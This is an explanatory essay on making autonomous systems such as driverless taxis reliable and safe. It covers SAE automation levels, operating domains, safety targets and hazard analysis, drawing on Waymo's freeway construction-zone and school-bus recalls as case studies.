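# Making autonomous systems reliable and safe, and why their deployment has taken longer than forecast

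## Autonomy, reliability and safety: the basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal without a person approving each action. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, underwater inspection vehicles and software agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks on someone's behalf. Engineers have demonstrated working systems for decades, but getting them into unsupervised service, where they have to work for paying customers in whatever conditions arise, has taken much longer than most of their builders expected.

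Driverless cars show the gap between forecasts and deployment most clearly. Around 2016, virtually every major carmaker and technology company was predicting widespread deployment by 2020, as the transport engineer Steven Shladover recalled about five years later in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*. By 2020, at most a handful of advanced prototypes had driven on public roads without a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over. At the end of 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells more than 500,000 rides a week but operates in only 15 markets, according to the news site Infobae in *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). In November, the company stopped carrying passengers on freeways.

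Everyday speech doesn't distinguish between a car that can drive, one that drives reliably and one that drives safely. Most of the work between a first demonstration and a public service goes into making a car that can already drive do so reliably and safely.

### What makes a system autonomous

A welding robot in a car factory is automated but hardly autonomous. It repeats a sequence that an engineer programmed, the parts arrive in the same position every time, and a cage keeps people out of reach. If someone opens the gate, a switch stops the robot. Engineers have removed nearly all variation from its surroundings, so it has to make almost no decisions.

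An aircraft autopilot measures height, heading and speed, and corrects for the wind. But pilots set its targets and monitor it, and air traffic controllers keep other aircraft at a distance. The autopilot can also disconnect and return control to the pilots when conditions exceed its limits.

A driverless taxi has no cage around it and no pilot on board. It shares the street with cyclists, roadworks, ambulances and people who step out from behind vans, and its software has to identify them and predict what they will do next. The taxi must handle a much wider range of situations than the welding robot, with nobody checking, and this is a bigger difference between them than the taxi's more sophisticated computers.

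Engineers accept this extra difficulty because an autonomous machine can do things that a simpler one can't, such as inspecting a radioactive area without a person going in. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 researchers compared 11 such projects, among them a mine-inspection drone, a hospital triage assistant and a robot for catching space debris. It concludes that autonomy makes a system's behaviour harder to predict, and that how to assure such systems (produce good grounds for confidence in them) remains unresolved.

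SAE International, the engineering body behind the standard vocabulary of automated driving, avoids the word "autonomous". Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) objects that a vehicle that depends on outside communication is cooperative, not self-sufficient, and that even the most advanced vehicle follows its users' commands and so does not govern itself. The objection has some merit, since a driverless taxi with staff on call is not self-sufficient. The word is still useful if it means only that nobody approves each action.

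### Sensing, predicting, planning and acting

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane.

Sensing comes first. Software merges data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into one picture, such as a stationary van 30 metres ahead, a cyclist to the right and an oncoming car. A detailed map supplies the position of lanes and kerbs. The software then predicts how the picture will change. The van will probably stay put, the cyclist will probably swing out to pass it, and someone may step out from behind it. Planning means choosing a path and a speed that allow for those possibilities, perhaps by slowing down and letting the cyclist go first. Acting turns the plan into steering and braking.

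The loop repeats many times a second, and each time the taxi's own movement has changed what its sensors can see and how other people are reacting to it. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the sensing software misses the person behind the van, the prediction won't include them, and even a perfect planner may plan a path through them.

SAE International divides the driving task into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. Its definition excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel.

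Some parts of the loop follow rules that a programmer wrote, while others are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Learned components are hardest to do without in sensing, because nobody can write down rules for what a pedestrian looks like in every coat, posture and light. Engineers show a neural network a very large number of examples and adjust it until it labels them correctly. Farrell and colleagues list a learned component at work in two workshop projects, and both components are used for sensing. One interprets sonar images for an underwater vehicle, and the other finds the fire for a firefighting drone. Machine learning was not central in eight of the other nine projects, and in the ninth, a nuclear inspection robot, industry requirements restrict the use of machine learning.

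Driverless cars rely more heavily on data, for prediction as well as sensing. According to *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars*, a Communications of the ACM article from the early 2020s, Waymo used data from more than 20 million miles of real driving and more than 20 billion simulated miles so its software could anticipate what other road users would do.

Farrell and colleagues describe this choice as a compromise, because people can usually inspect and verify written rules more easily, while learned components scale better to messy problems. A learned component may also fail in a situation its training data hardly covered. Communications of the ACM describes a Tesla whose cameras did not pick out the white side of a truck against a bright sky. Each such situation is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet regularly meets some of them. Engineers call these situations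 edge cases or the long tail.

### Reliability, failure, hazard, risk and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time or distance under stated conditions. A taxi may complete 99.9% of its trips on dry streets in Phoenix, but its reliability in a Denver snowstorm is unknown until someone measures it there.

A failure is the event in which a system stops doing its job. SAE International defines failure more narrowly, as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its share of the driving. For systems that only support a human driver, SAE excludes momentary lapses caused by the limits of the design, so a car can behave dangerously without a failure by SAE's definition.

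A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. If a taxi drifts towards the kerb on one trip in 10,000, and one drift in 100 ends in a collision, the hazard causes an average of one collision per million trips. Engineers can reduce the risk by making drifts rarer, by making a collision less likely after a drift, or by slowing the car so that a collision does less damage.

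Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. No vehicle is free of all risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

A hazard can be serious even if nobody has been harmed. The Associated Press article *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California on 5 November 2026. The company said that its recent encounters with construction zones on that freeway involved no injuries or collisions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still barred its driverless cars from California freeways, saying that repeated incursions into places where people were working posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department's reasoning is sound under the definitions above, because the lack of injuries on one night is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

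A system can have either reliability or safety without the other. Without its cage, the welding robot would still make every weld on time, so it would be as reliable as before. But it would be unsafe, because a worker could walk into the path of the arm, which has no means of detecting people. A taxi whose software fails on one trip in ten would be far too unreliable to be useful as transport, but it would be fairly safe if it pulled over to an empty shoulder, switched on its hazard lights and called for help each time.

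The taxi is safe because of its fallback, which is what a system does when it cannot continue. A good fallback requires a safe state that the system can reach, and not every system has one. A car can usually stop, although SAE International acknowledges that it may have to stop in its lane of travel, where another driver could hit it. Reaching a safe state is harder for a drone that loses its signal in an underground mine. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes such a drone, for which engineers worked on a fallback in which it retraces its path and lands.

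Engineers can therefore make a car somewhat safer but less reliable by having it stop whenever the right action is uncertain. But a taxi service whose cars constantly stop has no customers, and cars stopped all over the city are also a hazard. A public service must be both safe and reliable, which is much harder to achieve than either alone.

### The SAE levels and the operating domain

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what, the person or the system.

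| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or steps in for a moment | Drives | Car with automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and takes over at once when needed | General Motors' Super Cruise |
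| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Takes over when the system asks | Traffic-jam system for freeways |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions, and its own fallback | Rides as a passenger | Driverless taxi in a mapped part of a city |
| 5 | Does all of this wherever a typical driver could manage | Rides as a passenger | A car that could replace a human driver on any road |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for unsupervised service. At Level 3 a person is still the fallback, who need not watch the road but must be ready to respond when the system alerts them. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4 the system must be able to reach a safe stop without human help, even if everyone on board is asleep.

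The levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the system, not how well the system performs its share, though people often read them as a score. A manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE International notes that no set of tests could settle the level conclusively. A prototype intended for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a safety driver sits in it and intervenes.

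A higher level of automation does not always mean a harder driving task. The driverless shuttles that have carried passengers around airports for decades are Level 4, but they run on a fixed course, and physical barriers keep everything else off it. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather has a far harder task.

The two differ in their operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain. This is the stated set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work: places, types of road, weather, speeds, and times of day. All the conditions have to hold at once. If a taxi's domain is a set of mapped city streets in no more than light rain, it leaves that domain when the rain becomes heavy or when it crosses the city boundary. Levels 1 to 4 have such limits. Level 5 has none, and neither does Level 0, where a person does all the driving. A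 description of what a system can do therefore has to include both its level and its domain.

The limits usually reflect what the technology can handle, though a company may also set them for commercial reasons, and they can shrink as well as grow. Kelety reported that after the California ban, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the ban did not cover. The service remained Level 4 but operated in a smaller domain.

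### Why a good demonstration says so little

Suppose a driverless car fails, on average, once in 1,000 trips. Its makers invite journalists to watch 20 trips. If each trip is independent of the others, the chance that all 20 go well is

0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

or about 98%. A car a thousand times better, which fails once in a million trips, would get through the same 20 trips about 99.998% of the time. The journalists will almost certainly see a flawless performance either way, and they have next to no means of telling which car they rode in. Even a car that fails once in 100 trips has an 82% chance of a perfect day.

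At 500,000 rides a week, roughly Waymo's present volume, a fleet of the cars that fail once in 1,000 trips would have about 500 failures a week, while a fleet of the better car would have about one every two weeks. Whether those failures hurt anyone depends on the fallback, but a company can hardly run a public service with 500 failures a week unless its fallback is exceptionally good.

The calculation also overstates what a demonstration shows, because it assumes that the 20 trips resemble ordinary use. The makers usually choose the route, rehearse it and wait for decent weather. Simulation tests have a similar weakness. In the space-debris project that Farrell and colleagues describe, some requirements that the robot appeared to meet in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

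A demonstration shows that a system can do a task, but deployment also requires evidence of how often the system will fail over far more trips than anyone can stage, and a plan for when it does. Operators deploy in stages. Waymo spent the first part of 2026 testing in San Diego with safety drivers and planned to give driverless rides to its employees before the public (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego*, 2026). In September, it began gradually admitting members of the public (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

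Behind a launch like that lies a longer sequence of work, roughly in this order:

1. Choose the operating domain and decide how safe the system must be within it.
2. Find the hazards, including those that come from learned components.
3. Design the system so that it contains its own errors, with independent checks and a fallback.
4. Test it until there is enough evidence of its reliability.
5. Arrange for people to supervise it or to help from a distance.
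6. Decide whether to approve its release, on the strength of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
7. Run the service, record crashes and failures, correct their causes, and widen the domain when the record supports it.

Teams overlap these steps and sometimes have to return to an earlier one. Since November, Waymo has again been testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and California will keep its restrictions until the company shows it has corrected the problem.

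## Choosing where the system will work and how safe it must be

Before a company can test driverless taxis in earnest, it has to decide where and when they will drive (their operating domain) and how often they may hurt someone. Each decision limits the other. Cars that can meet a safety target on dry city streets at 25 mph may miss it on a freeway at 65 mph, so a company that wants to launch early usually shrinks the operating domain until its cars can meet the target.

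### Writing an operating domain

"San Francisco in decent weather" is too vague a description of where automated cars may drive, because two engineers could see the same weather and disagree about whether the cars may go out. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British Standards Institution specification, sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery is everything that doesn't move, from school zones and gradients to temporary road structures. Environmental conditions are mainly the weather, and dynamic elements are the traffic and the automated vehicle itself. The specification also sets units, such as millimetres per hour for rain and lux for light.

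The international standard from ISO (2023) drew on this work and has largely replaced it. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying the international standard. ISO asks for objective boundaries and counts wireless connectivity among the environmental conditions, which matters for a car that calls remote staff for advice.

A domain for a small taxi service might look like this (the figures are invented):

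| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped streets inside a drawn boundary; no freeways; no lanes closed for works |
| Speed | Posted limits up to 45 mph on dry roads; at most 30 mph in rain |
| Weather | Rain up to 5 mm an hour; visibility above 150 metres; no snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night, but only on lit streets after dark |
| Road users | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians; no parades or crowds in the road |
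| Communications | No gap of more than 10 seconds in the data link to remote staff |

The speed limit, like many real limits, depends on the weather. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle whose top speed falls from 70 mph on a dry road to 40 mph in rain.

Under Khastgir's rules, a system must handle everything that falls under a broad term in the description of where it will work, mentioned or not, so a shorter description requires the system to handle more. If the entry for roads says only "city streets", the cars must handle every kind of junction, surface and temporary structure found on city streets.

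Real domains can be very broad. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California in August, covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at every speed limit and every hour of the day, in all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. But Waymo reserves the right to restrict its cars further at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather. The filing therefore gives only the outer limit, and the company sets tighter working limits within it from day to day.

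California took years to widen the outer limit this far. The first permit to test without a safety driver, in October 2018, allowed city streets, rural roads and highways with limits of 65 mph, in fog and light rain, according to Auto Rental News' *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). The California DMV (the state's Department of Motor Vehicles) described a later permit for commercial service as covering parts of only two counties, again with a 65 mph cap. By March 2025 the department had approved the present wording on roads, speeds and weather. In November 2025 it expanded the permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

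Waymo could not immediately use all of that area because a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, also had to agree. The commission gave its approval in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the first regulator. Waymo may have caused some of the delay, since it had to supplement its filing.

### Detecting the edge of the domain

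ISO distinguishes between the conditions a system was designed for, the conditions where someone wants to use it, and the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. It accepts that no written description of operating conditions will cover everything that happens where the system is used. A vehicle therefore has to keep checking that its surroundings are within its limits and act when they are not.

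Khastgir describes the possible responses. The vehicle can continue in a reduced mode, for example at a lower speed. It can manoeuvre to a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, which the standards call a minimal risk condition. At Level 3, it can prompt the driver to take over. Waymo commits in its filing that its cars will be capable of the stable stop, with or without a trained driver on board.

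How well these limits work depends on whether the vehicle can detect that it has reached one. A boundary on a map is easy because the car tracks its position, and the route planner can reject trips that cross the line. A time-of-day limit requires only a clock. Weather is harder because rain can start on one side of a city and not the other, though an operator can watch forecasts and recall the whole fleet. A lane closure that began twenty minutes ago may not be on any map, so the car has to recognise it from cones and signs.

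Learned components add a further difficulty, because a system can be within its written operating limits and still receive data that its training didn't cover. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies its ideas to aircraft that land by camera, distinguishes monitors that check conditions such as the vehicle's state from monitors that check whether incoming data resemble the training data. An aircraft could approach a runway in daylight and clear air, within every written limit, while low sun on wet tarmac produces an image unlike anything in its training set. The paper also points out that engineers often choose machine learning precisely because they can't fully specify the operating conditions, which makes it awkward to then ask them for a full specification.

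A system can detect a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, records that the car detected the water, identified it as possibly impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, on the day of the event, it narrowed the cars' operating domain through weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

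The new limit rules out much more driving than is dangerous. On a rainy day, most faster roads at risk of flooding are not under water, but the cars now avoid them anyway because an operator can act on a forecast and a map more reliably than its cars can judge a flood. Operators often have to base a restriction on something the system can detect, even though this rules out some safe driving.

### What each restriction costs

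A 20-mile trip across a large city takes 20 minutes at 60 mph on a freeway and 48 minutes at an average of 25 mph on surface streets. On surface streets, the car can make fewer than half as many such trips in a day, so each trip has to cover more of the car's cost. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* predicts that losing California's freeways will affect routes, ride lengths and how Waymo's prices compare with Uber's and Lyft's.

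A speed limit for rain works the same way. With Khastgir's figures, a 35-mile motorway journey takes 30 minutes in the dry and about 52 in the wet. A taxi service that doesn't drive in rain loses a larger share of its trips than of its operating hours, because people want taxis most when it rains, and a customer who can't count on a ride home may not take a taxi out.

How much a restriction limits a service depends on where the service operates. Waymo's exclusion of widespread snow hardly matters in San Francisco. In Denver, where Kelety reports that the company also offers rides, a similar limit would close the service on some winter days. Restrictions can also close whole markets temporarily. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction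 zone incidents*.

### Does control of the surroundings explain the order of arrival?

An operator can make a domain easier by restricting it or by changing the place with fences, signals and rules about who may enter. If such control matters most, we would expect autonomous systems to have been deployed first where operators had the most of it.

| Setting | What the operator controls | Start of service without a driver | Present state |
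|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse vehicles | Floor, layout, lighting, who may enter | 1950s for carts that followed a wire; 2000s for large robot fleets | Routine; Amazon alone had deployed a million robots by 2025 |
| Metros | Track, signals and every other train | Early 1980s, in Kobe and Lille | Routine in dozens of cities, though many older lines keep drivers |
| Mine haul trucks | Roads, all vehicles on site, who may enter | 2008, in Chile and Australia | Well over a thousand trucks, mostly at large open-pit mines |
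| City taxis | Own cars, and the choice of streets, hours and weather | 2020, in Phoenix | Large services in some cities; Waymo's are off the freeways |
| Motorway freight | Own trucks, and the choice of route, hours and weather | 2025, between Dallas and Houston | Early commercial service on selected routes |

Autonomous systems entered service in every setting where the operator controls the whole site at least 12 years before they did on public roads. Such control makes the setting more predictable. A driverless metro train never has to work out what another train will do, because the signalling system assigns each one its own stretch of track. At an automated mine, the operator can put a radio and a satellite positioning unit on every vehicle and keep pedestrians off the haul roads. The trucks still need sensors, but they rarely encounter anything unexpected. Mines were automated later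 than metros, which is consistent with their dust, mud and shifting roads.

Motorway freight fits less well with the idea that autonomous systems arrive first in simpler settings. A motorway has no crossings, hardly any pedestrians, and traffic that all moves one way, yet driverless trucks reached motorways about five years after driverless taxis reached the streets of Phoenix. Waymo's cars also took about five years to move from city streets to public freeway rides.

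A motorway is a simple environment, but the operator can't control the other drivers, the roadworks or the police there. Higher speeds also make stopping harder. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres from 25 mph but needs 84 metres from 65 mph, where it has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy. A loaded truck usually needs even more distance. Stopping in the lane is a tolerable fallback on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on a motorway, where the operator can't stop the vehicles behind. The operator of a mine or a metro can.

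Control explains the gap of decades between closed sites and public roads quite well, but the order of deployment on public roads also seems to depend on how easily the vehicle can reach a safe state. These five settings were picked with hindsight, so they are a weak test of this explanation, and economic differences between them weaken it further. Mining companies had unusually good reasons to automate, since haul trucks run day and night in remote places where drivers are expensive. Control doesn't guarantee adoption either. Many metros that could run without drivers still have them, partly because an old line may need new signals and platform doors before conversion.

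### Waymo on freeways

Waymo widened its operating domain to include freeways and then had to narrow it again. It has offered freeway rides to the public twice, for about six months and then for about three and a half months.

Waymo had aimed to drive on freeways since it began as a Google project in 2009. In November 2025, it started carrying riders on them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Waymo started cautiously, using freeways for only some trips and working with the highway patrols of Arizona and California, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*.

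Regulators had not been the main obstacle, since the 2018 permit let Waymo test driverless cars on 65 mph highways seven years before the public could take rides there. Baron reports that Waymo engineering director Pierre Kreitmann warned that collisions would be more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity differ from those on city streets. Waymo had problems with both within a year.

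According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more cars did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up amid construction signs and flashing lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

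The company stopped freeway rides and traced the events to two faults. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. It also sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard, so a car might steer between the cones, and better cameras would not have fixed this planning fault.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 8 June, and the company's report is dated 12 June (NHTSA, 2026). The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving. Because Waymo owns them all, it could send them new software between 16 and 29 June without anyone bringing a car to a garage. The update improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help.

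The recall report says Waymo's freeway operations resumed on 25 June, whereas Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, put the return at the end of July. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the cars first drove without public passengers.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the newest recall documents, eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 6 November, the day after the three-car incursion on US 101, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly used the shoulder in an attempt to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

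California's order took effect on 11 November but did not become public until 17 November. It bars both passenger rides and driverless testing on the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (Popa, 2026) quotes the department's statement that the incursions had continued "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions". To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The order and Waymo's own pause elsewhere stopped freeway rides in five of the 15 metropolitan areas the company serves, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

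On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police officers directing traffic by hand. The journalist Andrew Hawkins, interviewed in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), thought an update for the freeway problem had already gone out, but that seems to be true only of the hand signals. In the Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company said it was still working on the closed-lane problem. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the recalls appeared to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and that the remedy for closed lanes was still to keep the cars off freeways.

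The recall report lists 13 incursions in April and May, before the June update, and 11 incidents in October and November, after it. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, these counts don't show whether the rate fell. The update clearly didn't remove the problem, and even a lower rate would leave crews working on foot behind the cones at some risk.

In its August filing, Waymo listed freeways with no exception for roadworks, in effect claiming that its cars could handle roadworks. When this proved wrong, Waymo couldn't exclude only the closed lanes, because a car that can't reliably recognise a closed lane can't reliably avoid one. It had to exclude the whole freeway, as with the flooded roads. The business has survived on surface streets, though its weekly ride count leaves out the freeway trips that people now take with someone else.

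### How safe is safe enough?

The other decision is the safety target. Most proposals start from the human driver, but they differ over which human.

**The average driver.** About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving. Engineers who work on aircraft or industrial machines count failures per hour, so a comparison needs a speed. At an average of 30 mph,

(1.2 ÷ 100,000,000) × 30 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

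or roughly 4 in 10 million. At 65 mph the same rate per mile comes to almost 8 in 10 million per hour. The choice of unit can therefore make a freeway look twice as dangerous as a street on which each mile is equally risky.

Aviation regulators usually limit each type of catastrophic failure to one in a billion flight hours. They started from about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, and divided the result among an assumed 100 types of catastrophic failure. The limit for all the systems of one aircraft together is therefore one in 10 million hours, which is less than four times stricter than the road figure at 30 mph. Comparing the road figure with the limit for a single type of failure, which is about 360 times stricter, is misleading. Even the comparison with the combined limit is inexact, because the road figure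 covers individual deaths from every cause, including reckless driving, while the aviation figure covers system failures that could each kill everyone on board.

The average also includes deaths in crashes that involve a drunk driver, which make up around 30% of US road deaths. Without them, the rate would be nearer 0.8 per 100 million miles, so a system that only matched the average could be noticeably less safe than a sober driver. The average covers snowstorms, old cars and unlit country roads too, so a fleet that avoids snow should beat it even if its software is no better than a typical driver. A fair baseline has to match the fleet's roads, weather and types of vehicle. Waymo says its comparisons use statistically comparable human benchmarks.

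Some people want a stricter target. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that self-driving vehicles need "a higher standard". According to Baron, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies are open about safety. These positions are compatible because even a fleet ten times safer than the average driver would kill someone if it drove far enough.

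Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, so the comparison excludes drunk and reckless drivers. Nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers alone, so engineers have to model them. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking, at up to about 7.6 metres per second squared. Suppose the other car is travelling 10 metres per second slower. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes and by about another 6.6 metres during braking, even if the brakes reach full force at once. If the other car cuts in less than about 18 metres ahead, the model driver hits it, and the regulation wouldn't require the automated system to avoid the collision.

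Comparing the cars with a careful and competent driver can reveal failures that crash statistics miss. Rivers notes that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and none of the 11 closed-lane incidents this autumn involved a collision. But Hawkins told KJZZ that a human driver would have had no trouble with most of these situations, so the cars failed by this standard. California similarly demanded evidence that the cars can handle particular situations, rather than a better crash rate.

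The weakness of testing a machine on a list of situations is that someone has to choose them. The machine may handle every cut-in on the list better than any person and still make a mistake on an ordinary night that no competent person would, such as driving between cones into a work crew. A regulator also learns little from a pass about how often the machine will fail in situations outside the list.

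**A fixed failure rate.** Engineers can instead start from a number and divide it among the hazards. Suppose a company aims for half the US average, or 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, and allows construction zones 1% of that. Suppose also that one incursion in 1,000 kills somebody. The permitted rate of incursions is then

(0.6 ÷ 100,000,000) × 0.01 × 1,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁸ per mile

or about one in every 17 million miles. This gives the team something definite to design for, long before it has driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed to check the overall death rate directly.

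The calculation is less precise than it looks, because the "one in 1,000" is a guess. If the true figure is one in 100, the permitted rate drops to one incursion in 170 million miles. Failure rates also suit parts that wear out at random better than they suit software, which repeats a mistake whenever the same conditions return. Seven cars entered the Bay Area's closed lanes on a single day in May, which would have been almost impossible under a budget that treated those incursions as independent events. The calculation also leaves out any hazard the team has not yet identified.

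## Finding hazards when part of the system is learned from data

The established methods for finding hazards date from when people wrote every rule a machine followed. They still catch many hazards, but they are less suitable when part of the machine has learned its behaviour from examples.

Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin, Texas, shows how the methods work and where they fall short. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers behind it must stop and wait, as must oncoming drivers on an undivided road. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had confirmed 24 violations by mid-January 2026. None involved a collision.

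### From a hazard to a test

ISO 26262 is the baseline safety standard for electronics and software in production cars. It covers faults such as a failed sensor, a broken wire or a programming mistake. Its hazard analysis starts with a list of hazardous events, each of which combines something the vehicle might do wrong with a situation where that could cause harm. For example, the car might move off while children are crossing to a stopped school bus. The team then rates each event on three scales.

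| Scale | What it measures | Rating for the school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S0 to S3) | How badly people could be hurt | S3: a car can kill a child |
| Exposure (E0 to E4) | How often a vehicle is in the situation | E3: at least once a month, but not on nearly every trip |
| Controllability (C0 to C3) | How easily the driver or others could avoid the harm | C3: nobody is at the wheel, and a small child may not jump clear |

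The exposure rating is based on a rough calculation. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Even 2,000 encounters a week across about 3,000 cars would average nearly three per car each month.

Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which sets how rigorously the team must design, review and test. Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. The school-bus event scores 9, so it gets level C. The controllability scale assumes that someone is driving. In a driverless car, most serious hazards score C3, so the scale does little to distinguish them.

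From the rated event the team derives a safety goal (never pass a school bus with active signals), then detailed requirements, and it links each requirement to tests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes this traceable mapping as something ISO 26262 encourages. An untested requirement then shows up as a gap in the table. For the school bus, part of the table might look like this:

| Requirement | Test |
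|---|---|
| Stop short of the bus once its arm starts to extend, from any approach | Track runs with a real bus, from ahead, behind and side streets, by day and in the dark |
| Stay stopped until the arm is in and the red lights are off | Replays of recorded encounters with short and long waits |
| Let no other driving goal cut the wait short | Simulations in which the waiting car seems to be in the bus's way |

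Waymo's cars broke the last of these requirements. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that its software has features to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a waiting car was obstructing the bus, so the car drove on to get out of the way. The features existed before the release but had not caused this behaviour.

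The wording of a hazard matters as much as coverage. Waymo's recall describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then set off too early. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) is broader, covering any passing of a bus that is preparing to load, loading or finishing, or that has its arm out at any time. A car that never slowed down would fall under the regulator's definition, but a test written from the recall's description might not include it.

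### Harm without a fault

No part of the Waymo cars had broken. The August change fits more naturally under ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", although one could also call it a programming mistake and treat it under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when everything works as built but the design is inadequate for the situation, because a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough or because nobody specified what should happen. It also covers foreseeable misuse.

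ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car waits for a bus, and tests confirm it | Engineers have seen cars move off early and have not yet fixed it |
| Unknown | The car would cope with a situation nobody has tried | The car would move off early in a situation nobody has tried |

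Engineers shrink the known unsafe group by redesigning the system or restricting its use. They shrink the unknown unsafe group by searching for hazards through test drives, simulation and reports from systems in service. They can never prove that the unknown group is empty, so they have to argue that what remains is small enough.

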